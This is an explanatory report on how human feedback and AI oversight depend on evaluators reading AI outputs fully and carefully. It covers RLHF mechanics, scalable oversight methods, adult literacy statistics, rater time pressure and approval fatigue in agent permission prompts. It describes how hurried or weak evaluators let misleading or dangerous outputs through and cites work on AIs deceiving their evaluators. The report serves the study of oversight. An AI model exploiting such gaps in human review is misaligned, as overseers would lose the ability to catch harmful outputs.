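# Human feedback and AI oversight when evaluators read poorly or in haste

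## What does training on human judgement ask evaluators to do?

Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test them partly on the judgement of people who read what the models write. Some of these readers are raters paid to judge outputs, others are specialists in a field, and many are ordinary users who press a button under an answer. In this report, an evaluator is anyone whose judgement helps to train, test or approve an AI output. Most methods for collecting these judgements assume that the evaluator read the output carefully and understood it, but the model learns from the judgement even if the evaluator read poorly or in a hurry.

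The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people will probably prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces its roots to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose, and dates its current form to 2017. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (online text, 2026) gives this as a main reason the method works.

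### One choice, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and it writes two answers. Answer A has six tidy paragraphs, with advice in the fifth to add white vinegar to the sodium hypochlorite solution for extra strength. Sodium hypochlorite solution is household bleach, and mixing it with vinegar gives off chlorine gas. Answer B gives safe advice in three plain sentences.

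An evaluator sees two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces also let evaluators rate how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, but developers have commonly kept only the winner for training. These recorded choices make up the preference data. Developers use the same format to teach refusals. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), each record commonly pairs a harmless answer with a harmful one and marks the harmless one as preferred.

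Next, developers use the preference data to train a reward model, which estimates, as a single number, how much evaluators would like an answer. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from where it started. Without one, Casper and colleagues note, language models often start producing nonsense. Developers may repeat this process many times. No person has to read the answers while the reward model scores them, so anything the evaluators missed at the start goes uncorrected.

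The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that became the backbone of reward modelling, according to *Lecture 8* (2026) of Lambert's course. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an evaluator chooses one answer over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A wins is about 0.73. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when A scores three points higher. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it.

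Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from evaluators' choices. If 100 evaluators compare the two mould answers and 73 pick A, perhaps because it looks thorough, the best-fitting scores put A about one point ahead (the natural logarithm of 73/27 is 0.99). The chatbot then learns to write more answers like A, including what A says about vinegar.

A choice between two outputs also doesn't show how much better the winner was. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of output is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10 when the evaluator notices its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and seems worth nothing otherwise. The second kind is worth at least 4 on average, but it loses 60% of comparisons, so the preference data will rank it lower.

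### Who does the judging, and what they see

In the classic form, people are paid to compare model responses. Lambert writes that most of the preference data behind popular models comes from professional workforces, who follow long instructions with many corner cases. A small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

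Experts more often grade a single answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that task. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some items are hard rules that anyone can check, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others, such as engaging language or the absence of irrelevant detail, require judgement about the whole text. A rubric at least shows evaluators what to look for, unlike a bare choice between two answers.

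Ordinary users give feedback with a thumbs up or down, or by choosing between two chatbot answers shown side by side. On Arena, a public comparison site, visitors vote between the answers of two models and may declare a tie. These evaluators have no instructions and no obligation to read to the end. They may also lack information they need to judge an answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users rate answers drawn from web pages the users never saw.

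The newest kind of judgement is approving the actions of an AI agent, a model that can run commands and change files by itself. The agent asks a person for permission before it acts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They do reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and swapped one request in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%.

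### How much of this work people still do

People now do a smaller share of the judging than they used to. An AI judge, a language model used in place of a human evaluator, can compare two answers for less than a cent, while a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback became the default after some early argument over whether it worked well enough. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, the change replaces the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does.

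For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically, for instance against a known solution, instead of relying on anyone's preference. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses these verifiable rewards alongside RLHF and a newer approach that rewards open-ended answers for meeting a rubric. In the rubric approach, an AI judge still assesses each criterion, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

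Approval of commands is also shifting from people to automated checks. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people stopped 13.6%. From 14 August 2026, the company made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Anthropic ran the study itself. The testers' own files were not at risk, so working programmers might do better, but they would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the automated check. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

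Human judgement remains important in some areas. Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although nobody outside knows the exact balance of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models. AI judges do much of the scoring in model tests, but people still have to create the tests and establish the right answers. Some companies train on users' choices, while others only use them to compare versions of a product. On mixed tasks, sending the hard cases to people and the rest to AI judges seems to work best. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence beat using either alone for fact-checking.

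If the work is dividing along those lines, people are left with the difficult outputs, many of which will be long or technical. Each judgement they make then requires more careful reading than the average one did a few years ago.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates over AI feedback that human data is noisy but has little bias, and AI data is the reverse. Noise is less harmful than bias because random mistakes tend to cancel out across many evaluators. The rule therefore depends on human mistakes being random. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across evaluators. If most people who hurry skip the same paragraph, collecting more of their choices will not correct the error.

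### Why scalable oversight still ends with a reader

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not check well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) presents its two standard definitions together. The older, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), concerns how to use limited human oversight efficiently, for example by combining a few evaluations against the true standard with frequent use of an imperfect substitute that takes less effort. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on skill, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of what the task requires.

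An evaluator who struggles with a page of dense prose already faces the second problem, although people usually discuss it in relation to future systems that surpass the best experts.

The proposed techniques change what the person has to read, but they still rely on a person's judgement. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a human judge decides. In critique, a model points out flaws for the human supervisor to weigh. In market-making, which is related to debate, a single AI tries to shift the belief of an automated judge. This comes closest to doing without a human reader, but the judge is trained to predict what a person would conclude. Human judgement is hard to avoid because the aim is to make the system do what people want, and at some point people have to provide information about what they want.

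The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often each round of checking lets a false claim through and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying the method has to supply both rates for their application, and the second depends partly on how well its users read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliable oversight despite systemic human error among the research frontiers, so the field does not regard the problem as solved.

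Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. They also argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. The definition behind that figure requires a human to supervise and approve the outputs but, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, not to understand them.

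### The reading assumption

A thumbs up and a formal debate have little in common as procedures, but both work as intended only if the evaluator can and does read what is on the screen. That assumption has three parts:

1. The evaluator reads the whole output. Someone who stops after the third paragraph of answer A never meets the vinegar.
2. The evaluator understands it. Someone who reaches the fifth paragraph without knowing that sodium hypochlorite is bleach has read the sentence and missed the danger.
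3. The evaluator has time to check it. Someone who half remembers that bleach and vinegar do not mix needs a minute to look it up, and some rating tasks run on a timer.

Lang and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical analyses of RLHF mostly assume the evaluator observes everything. Under that assumption, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. This guarantee can fail under partial observation, when the evaluator sees or understands only part of the output. Casper and colleagues note that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect, even when all the information is on the page.

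Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF measures real preferences. They argue that RLHF assumes each person has a preference about the output and that the rating task captures it. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Similarly, an evaluator who has not taken in an answer can still submit a rating, though they can hardly have a preference about its content.

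Evaluators fall short of the assumption for different reasons, and a vote for answer A looks the same in the data whatever the reason. Lack of time is the easiest to produce on purpose. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help, four of the five participants together got 49% of the questions right, although the questions suit any fluent, college-educated reader who has enough time. The same time limit can evidently affect some evaluators far more than others, since the fifth participant got 89%. The researchers excluded that person because their design needed people who could not manage alone.

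Extra time does little for evaluators who cannot follow what they are reading. Casper and colleagues distinguish simple mistakes, which better procedures can reduce, from tasks too hard for people to judge well even with full information and plenty of time. For the hard tasks, they cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries. Weak reading does not fit neatly into either category, because a text that most adults find easy can still be too hard for the person judging it.

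An evaluator may also have the skill and time to read a text but not make the effort. Raters paid a fixed sum per item have a reason to put less work into each one, and some knowledge workers now hand such tasks to a chatbot. Skimming, or reading only part of a text or reading it too fast to take it all in, can come from a lack of either time or effort. Repetition makes the problem worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for clicking "approve" so often that one stops paying close attention. In the company's test, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Reading skill does not fade over fifty requests, so a loss of attention is the likelier explanation.

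## How well do adults read, and how well do AI raters read?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, tests how well adults aged 16 to 65 read in its Survey of Adult Skills, often called PIAAC. The latest round, in 2022 and 2023, covered 31 countries and economies with about 673 million adults between them. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* describes the survey as the only internationally comparable test of its kind. The OECD defines literacy as "accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts", which is close to what an evaluator's job involves.

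The OECD's *Adult literacy skills* reports that, on average, 26% of adults surveyed have low literacy, meaning they score at or below Level 1. Another 12% reach Level 4 or 5, the top of the scale. The survey is the best starting point for guessing how well evaluators read when nobody has selected them for reading ability, although it wasn't designed with AI in mind and paid raters are not a random sample of adults.

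### How the test works

*Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)*, the national report for England by Wheater, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), describes how the survey tests adults. Interviewers visit randomly chosen households and hand one adult in each a tablet. Everyone who takes the test starts with eight literacy and eight numeracy questions. People who fail these get only basic tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence makes sense. People who do well usually go straight to the main test, and those in between take both the basic tasks and the main test. The main test covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving, but each person answers questions on only two of the three, chosen at random.

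Nobody answers every question, so the OECD derives ten plausible scores for each person from their answers and background. These scores are better for estimating how whole populations perform than for judging individuals.

Many people also refuse to take part. The response rate was 73% in Korea, 38% in England and 28% in the United States. The OECD weights the results to match each population and then checks whether the people who refused might differ from those who agreed. It attached a medium caution to the English and American data and a high one to the Italian and Latvian data.

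### What readers at each level can do

Scores run from 0 to 500, and the OECD divides the scale into six levels. The table condenses the level descriptions that Wheater and colleagues reprint. The shares come from the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* and cover ages 25 to 64, so low literacy comes to 27% here, not 26%.

| Level | Score | Share of adults | What a reader can typically do |
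|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0–175 | 27%, together with Level 1 | Tell whether a simple sentence makes sense; find a single word or number in a very short text |
| 1 | 176–225 | (see above) | Find clearly signalled information on one page of up to a few hundred words |
| 2 | 226–275 | 31% | Find information in longer texts with some distractions; draw inferences from one piece of information or from neighbouring ones |
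| 3 | 276–325 | 30% | Work through long or dense texts; compare several pieces of information and judge their relevance or credibility |
| 4 and 5 | 326–500 | 12% | Weigh subtle claims across many pages; draw inferences that depend on background knowledge |

Adults with low literacy may therefore still be able to read. Peggy Carr, who headed the US statistics agency behind the American results, made the same point to NBC Philadelphia. Level 2 is also a modest standard. According to Education Week (2024), an adult at Level 2 can use a website to find out how to order a recycling cart, or follow a preschool's list of rules, but would have trouble finding a book's author with a library search engine.

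### The mould answer, level by level

The OECD did not test anyone on chatbot answers, so we can only infer how its levels apply to answer A, the one about bathroom mould with the vinegar advice in its fifth paragraph.

An evaluator at Level 1 could probably find out how long to leave the cleaner on the wall if the answer gave the time in plain words. The same person could find the word "vinegar" if someone asked whether the answer mentions it. But in a rating task, the evaluator only has to decide which answer is better, and that instruction doesn't direct them to the fifth paragraph.

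An evaluator at Level 2 can follow all six paragraphs and pick out the steps. But suppose the second paragraph warned against mixing bleach with vinegar and the fifth recommended it. To catch the contradiction, the evaluator would have to remember the warning when reading the advice three paragraphs later. Many people at Level 2 would probably miss it, because the Level 2 description covers only single or adjacent pieces of information. Comparing statements from different parts of a text is a Level 3 skill, and 58% of adults aged 25 to 64 score below Level 3.

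The original answer is harder still because it doesn't contradict itself. The evaluator must already know what sodium hypochlorite is and why it shouldn't be mixed with vinegar. The OECD's Level 4 descriptions include inferences of this kind, which rely on knowledge the text doesn't supply.

Knowledge doesn't follow reading level exactly, though. A professional cleaner with low literacy may recognise the chemical from the bottle, while a lawyer who reads at Level 4 may never have read the label. The levels are a better guide to who can work out what the answer advises than to who knows that the advice is dangerous.

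Research on children gives some support to the inference. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* reviews studies showing that poorer readers notice fewer inconsistencies in a text than their classmates, and are less likely to do anything about it when they fail to understand something. It is not known whether the gap is as large among adults judging AI outputs.

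### How many adults read poorly?

The same survey also reports that 31% of adults have low skills, a figure that is easy to confuse with the 26%. It counts anyone at or below Level 1 in literacy *or* numeracy. Of these adults, 64% are weak in both subjects, 20% in literacy only and 16% in numeracy only, according to the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* Leaving out the last group brings 31% down to 26%. The 26% is the relevant figure for evaluators who read text, but the 31% is fairer when an output contains statistics, because numeracy then matters too.

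Low literacy varies widely between countries, from 10% of adults in Japan to 53% in Chile. On the wider measure, which includes numeracy, the range is 13% to 61%, with England at 24% and the United States at 37%.

American literacy has fallen noticeably. NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), a release from the US government's education statistics centre, reports that 28% of adults were at Level 1 or below in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. Over the same period, the share at Level 3 or above fell from 48% to 44%, and the share at Level 2 fell from 33% to 28%, part of what Carr called a "dwindling middle". The University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) gives slightly different figures for the lowest group, 27% in 2023, up from 18% in 2012. A quarter of the adults with low literacy are between 55 and 65.

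The share of adults with low skills in literacy or numeracy rose significantly in 11 of the 27 countries that took part in both rounds of the survey, and fell in only two, Denmark and Finland. These results don't quite show that adults everywhere are losing the ability to read. The OECD also changed the test between rounds. It now counts basic sentence and passage tasks toward the main literacy score, which makes the bottom of the scale more accurate but harder to compare with the earlier round. It also added a short "doorstep interview" in 43 languages for people who couldn't complete the background questionnaire because of a language barrier. These people received no score in the earlier round. The OECD now estimates one from their background, and nearly all of them score at the bottom. They account for 1.6 points of the 31%, although the OECD leaves them out when it compares the two rounds.

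Many countries also now have more older adults and recent migrants, who score lower on average. When the OECD reweighted the new data to match the old mix of ages, genders and migration backgrounds, Austria's rise shrank from about ten percentage points to about six. With this adjustment, seven countries, including England and Canada, showed improvement. The adjustment made little difference in Czechia, Hungary and the Slovak Republic, so adults there do seem to read and calculate less well than a decade ago.

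For AI oversight, how well adults read matters more than the cause of any decline, because a company that collects feedback from the American public gets it from the population as it is, including newcomers and people over 55.

### How weak readers handle a text

The survey's basic tasks show how well people near the bottom of the scale read. People decide whether a sentence makes sense, and the tablet records how long they take. Adults at Level 1 need about six seconds per sentence, and those at the highest levels about four. The weakest readers get around 55% right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while those in the middle of Level 1 get about 90% right.

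Someone who guesses on this test will be right half the time, so if people guess whenever they fail to understand, a score of 90% means that they understood about 80% of the sentences. The test's sentences are short, and those in a chatbot's answer are usually longer.

The OECD sorts adults with low skills into four kinds of reader, according to whether they take more or less than 5.5 seconds per sentence and whether they make at least two mistakes. Fluent readers are fast and accurate, and effortful readers are slow but accurate. Struggling readers are slow and inaccurate. Surface readers are fast and inaccurate, and they are especially common in Israel, New Zealand, Poland and the United States. Each kind makes up about a quarter of the group on average. (The group includes people who are weak only in numeracy, which may account for some of the fluent readers.)

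Surface readers are probably the hardest evaluators to spot, because they finish on time. The OECD can't tell whether they are guessing, not trying or in the habit of answering quickly. Speed alone is weak evidence of how well a person has understood. Earlier research found poor readers who went through some sentences faster than skilled readers did. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, which reviews that work, adds that skilled adults typically read faster and look back less often, but that reading faster eventually reduces anyone's comprehension.

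Kodagoda and Wong (2008), in *Effects of low & high literacy on user performance in information search*, gave website search tasks to six people with low literacy and six with high literacy, using a UK Citizens Advice Bureau information kiosk. The low-literacy group took eight times as long and was still significantly less accurate. They spent only a third longer on each page but visited eight times as many pages. They also went back 13 times as often and were 13 times as likely to get lost.

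Twelve people are too few to take the multiples literally, and the kiosk is nearly two decades old, but the pattern is still informative. These users spent most of the extra time on pages that didn't help, because they had trouble telling which pages did. Slow reading of each page explains little of the extra time. An evaluator can get lost in the same way when checking a chatbot's claim online, but not when reading only the answer in front of them.

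Other weak readers stop searching too soon. Kodagoda, Wong and Khan cite earlier evidence, in *Open-card sort to explain why low-literate users abandon their web searches early*, that such users often quit because they believe they have found the information, or that it isn't there. *What We Know About Users with Limited Literacy Skills*, a guide for web designers from the US government health office ODPHP, likewise reports that these readers tend to take the first answer they find without checking it, and that they have difficulty telling good information from bad.

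Eye-tracking studies in the ODPHP guide show that some people skip words or whole sections, or start in the middle of a paragraph, and a dense block of text can make them skip it altogether. Others try to read every word because they can't scan for the important parts. Reading every word is more common when the stakes feel high, but few rating tasks feel high-stakes. An evaluator with low literacy may therefore read only the parts of a six-paragraph answer that look easy.

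Many of these people don't know that they read poorly. According to ODPHP, users with limited literacy often describe their own reading as good or very good, so asking evaluators how well they read will miss some poor readers.

### Reading in a second language

The survey tests reading in a country's own language or languages, so someone with a low score may read very well in another language. Of the people who could complete only the doorstep interview, 91% were born abroad, and 31% had some education beyond secondary school. NCES makes clear that the American results likewise describe literacy in English.

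Language makes a considerable difference. Adults aged 25 to 64 who were born in the country to native-born parents average 266 points in literacy. Immigrants average 247 if they speak the country's language at home and 229 if they don't. Even among people with degrees, immigrants who speak another language at home score 41 points lower than natives, which is most of a proficiency level. Part of these gaps may come from interrupted schooling and other effects of migration, since the OECD does not adjust the averages for background.

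Second-language readers are also slower. Among adults with low skills, the median time per sentence was 5.4 seconds for native speakers and 7.5 seconds for everyone else. This slowness may be easier to accommodate than other kinds. Brazier and Harvey, of Northumbria University, gave native and second-language English speakers search tasks like those people face on UK government websites. Spending longer reading the documents was associated with better performance only among the second-language speakers. If that holds for rating tasks, second-language evaluators may judge quite well with a generous time limit, and a tight limit would disadvantage them more than native speakers.

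Much rating work crosses languages and borders. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists Kenya, India, Venezuela and the Philippines among the places where people do data work for AI companies. None of the four took part in the latest round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, so its percentages don't describe them.

### Who becomes a rater

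Paid raters differ from the general public in education. In a sample of 215 online workers in *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020), about half of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and about a third of those on Prolific, a platform that mostly serves researchers, had a bachelor's degree. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) quotes an earlier review that called such workers "overeducated, underemployed" compared with the population. It also notes that little research exists on their cognitive abilities. One study it cites found that they learn more slowly than university students and may struggle with complex tasks.

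Employers may overestimate how well people with degrees read. Across the OECD, 13% of adults with a degree or similar qualification have low literacy, and only 60% reach Level 3. Among those who stopped after secondary school, 30% have low literacy. If half of a workforce of raters had degrees, the other half had stopped after secondary school, and each half read as well as the average for its group, about one rater in five would have low literacy. That is not far below the rate for all adults.

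That is almost certainly too pessimistic. People who dislike reading don't usually look for jobs that consist of reading, and those who can't follow the instructions tend not to last. But it does show that education alone solves only a small part of the problem, and that any real advantage raters have must come from self-selection and testing.

Even highly educated data workers are sometimes given tasks that don't match their training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers at 28 contractors and interviewed 15 of them. Some had master's degrees or doctorates. One worker with a PhD said the company had recruited experts in biology, then given them the same tasks as everyone else. Only 13% of respondents said they never get tasks for which they lack adequate training. The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may well be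 over-represented. The report also covers pay and deadlines more than reading.

Google's raters used to skip specialised answers if they lacked the expertise to judge them. In late 2024, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater who follows this instruction judges under partial observation, however well they read.

### What raters' entry tests measure

No published study seems to report how AI raters score on a standard reading test, whether on the OECD's scale or any other. Researchers do publish how they chose their raters, and the methods vary a great deal.

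Some projects choose raters by their credentials. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, used experts chosen for their education, professional experience and familiarity with language models. They include screenwriters, journalists and practising lawyers, so few of them are likely to be weak readers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers looked for raters with strong writing skills, on the theory that good writers would be better judges of which responses were helpful and harmless. That is a sensible guess, since it is hard to write well without reading well, but good readers may not be good judges.

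Other studies ask raters to judge their own reading. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) used 21 annotators, most of them non-native English speakers and many of them master's students. The annotators rated their English reading at 5.71 out of 6 on average, and none gave themselves less than 5. Ratings this close to the top of the scale can't separate good readers from adequate ones.

Vocabulary tests are more objective. In *Characterizing the Large‐Scale Structure of Multimodal Semantic Networks*, MTurk workers saw six real words and six invented ones, such as "mensible", for a second each, and had to classify at least eight of the twelve correctly to pass. Someone answering at random would pass about one time in five. A more important limitation is that a person can know every word in the answer about mould and still fail to connect its second paragraph with its fifth.

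The nearest thing to a direct measure is also a vocabulary test. *One test, many tongues* tested people in many languages on Prolific and on Cint, another recruiting platform, and found most participants quite fluent in English. Test scores correlated strongly with what people said about their own ability (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). This result and ODPHP's finding that weak readers overrate themselves are probably both right. People can tell when they are poor at a foreign language, but someone who has always read with difficulty in their own language has little to compare it with. However, the participants were research volunteers on general platforms, and a wide vocabulary is only one part of reading.

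A few projects test raters' comprehension. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) required MTurk workers to pass an English comprehension test modelled on the real task of checking facts in summaries. The researchers also made 5–10% of the items hidden questions with known answers, and rejected the work of anyone who failed them. For *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 language varieties, raters took practice tests that the researchers had already marked, and anyone who scored below 80% had to retrain. Raters from an outside contractor first had to pass a quiz on the guidelines.

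Tests like these may predict good rating better than a general reading score would, because they resemble the work. But a rater can do well on short practice items with clear answers and still miss a bad sentence in a long, fluent text. In MENLO the practice tests used English examples, even though most of the raters judged other languages. An outsider couldn't tell from any of the three projects that used a test (the fact-checking project, MENLO and the vocabulary screen) what share of the accepted raters reads at Level 3.

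Outsiders know even less about the raters for large commercial models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares how developers choose, instruct and check their raters. It finds "strikingly different" practices, which developers often justify only partly or not at all in their technical reports.

The differences are hard to quantify, but compared with the public, credentialed experts almost certainly read much better and tested crowd workers probably read somewhat better.

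### Ordinary users

Chatbot companies don't require a degree or a reading test before they record a user's thumbs-up, so the OECD's figures for the public come closer than any others to describing these evaluators.

Even so, 26% is not an estimate of how many users who leave feedback have low literacy, because they are not a random sample of chatbot users, who are themselves not a random sample of adults. People who read poorly might avoid a tool that answers in paragraphs, or they might use it more because it can explain a difficult letter in simpler words. The survey also leaves out everyone over 65 and everyone in countries that didn't take part.

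*ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India, a group outside the survey. The researchers characterise them as low-paid and having low literacy. The workers trusted the chatbot, were grateful for it and treated it as an authority. Although the researchers had warned them in training that it could be wrong, some still relied on it too heavily, often without verifying critical information. Poor reading may not be the main reason, as the researchers point to inexperience with digital technology and to a trust in AI that is especially strong in non-Western settings. But a thumbs up from such a user would count as much in the preference data as one from a doctor who had checked every line.

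## How much time do evaluators have, and how much do they read?

Someone who reads at Level 4 can still miss the vinegar in answer A if the job gives them no time or reason to read as far as the fifth paragraph. AI companies don't appear to publish how long their raters spend on each answer, so the evidence comes from raters' own accounts, a few experiments that recorded what people read, and Anthropic's figures on its users.

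### Deadlines and pay

Many raters work to an "average estimated time", a target their employer sets for each kind of task. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025, and 69% had such targets. More than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because of the time allowed, and 33% did so frequently.

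Unhappy workers may be over-represented, and 69% of 160 is only about 110 people, so the finding about short targets could be based on fewer than 60 of them. The workers' descriptions of the pay rules are more useful, because a rule works the same way however many people complain about it.

One rater at Telus, a large contractor, had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke any rules, even though the video could be three hours long. A rater who took ten minutes would be paid for only five, which at the survey's median wage of $15 an hour works out to $7.50 an hour. On Outlier, a platform for AI training work, some tasks expire at a fixed time limit and then pay nothing. A former Outlier worker described projects that averaged five minutes per task but included essay-length texts, which the worker had to read, grade and comment on.

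Slow raters may also lose their jobs. A worker on a Google project recalled the person in charge telling a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". Only 14% of respondents found their employer's performance measures completely clear. Raters who can see a timer but don't know how their employer judges quality will probably focus on speed.

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that the time limit for one rater of Google's Gemini chatbot fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, for answers of about 500 words. This is one person's account, but Bloomberg had reported similar time pressure when Gemini was called Bard. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, some raters earned as little as $14 an hour and sometimes had only three minutes for an answer.

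Google told TechCrunch that raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. The statement, which Android Authority reprinted, dates from an earlier controversy over raters judging topics they didn't know. Google added that raters also comment on style and format, which takes less time than checking facts. If the statement is right, a hurried Gemini rating doesn't go straight into training. It still affects what Google believes about the quality of Gemini's answers, and a company that measures quality badly may release the wrong version of a model.

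### What fits into fifteen minutes

How much a time limit matters depends on how fast people read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, while older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower. Brysbaert found that the 300 words a minute textbooks often give as normal is too high.

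At the average speed, one 500-word answer takes just over two minutes to read, and a pair takes a little over four. The table shows how many minutes each time limit leaves for looking up facts, comparing the answers and filling in the form. The slower reader in the last column reads 175 words a minute.

| Time limit | One answer, average reader | Two answers, average reader | Two answers, slower reader |
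|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27.9 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| 15 minutes | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| 5 minutes | 2.9 | 0.8 | None, with 125 words unread |
| 3 minutes | 0.9 | None, with 286 words unread | None, with 475 words unread |

A rater with 15 minutes can read two 500-word answers in full. Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 mostly reduces the time for checking, which falls by 58% for an average reader because reading takes as long as before. If it takes two minutes to look up a claim, that rater could check about thirteen claims under the old limit and five under the new one, and the two answers can easily contain more than thirteen.

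With five minutes, an average reader can finish both answers but can check almost nothing, and a slower reader can't finish. With three minutes, even the average reader has to skip something.

The table also understates the time raters need, because Brysbaert's average comes from people reading a text through once, mostly without looking for mistakes. Some old reading tests that Brysbaert reviews are closer to a rater's job, because students had to mark an out-of-place word near the end of each short paragraph. Students read very easy paragraphs at about 310 words a minute. On the Minnesota test, which used college-level paragraphs, they read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, two 500-word answers take nearly eight minutes, more than half of a 15-minute limit. The harder text probably explains some of the slowdown, but the students could spot the errors without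 any research.

Evaluators may also gain less from each minute of research when they are rushed. Allen and colleagues, who study how search engines could help people under time pressure, cite an experiment in which a medical search system improved the accuracy of clinical decisions by 32% under the least time pressure and by only 6% under the most. Raters checking a chatbot's claims in a hurry face a similar difficulty, because they have to accept the first result that looks relevant, which may be wrong or about something slightly different.

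### What raters read without a deadline

Raters don't necessarily read everything, even without a time limit. The best evidence comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* by de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), who describe their work as the first to analyse how annotators read. They recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific, all with an approval rate of at least 95% for earlier work on the site. Each person compared ten pairs of chatbot answers and chose the more helpful answer in each pair. Three people judged each pair, so the dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs and about 3,000 judgements.

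The researchers blurred all the text on the screen. Participants revealed words by moving the mouse over them, and the software recorded where the mouse went and how long it stayed. A word counted as read if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Earlier work had found that this method gives results close to those of eye-tracking, which needs special equipment and a visit to a laboratory. The researchers told participants to read normally, to read both answers carefully, and to reread anything they wanted to.

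On average, participants dwelt on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompts. The researchers expected coverage well below 100% even from careful readers, who don't need to linger on words like "a" or "the". But participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer and skipped more and more of them towards the end. Small words can't explain that pattern because they occur throughout a text, so many participants evidently made up their minds before they had finished reading.

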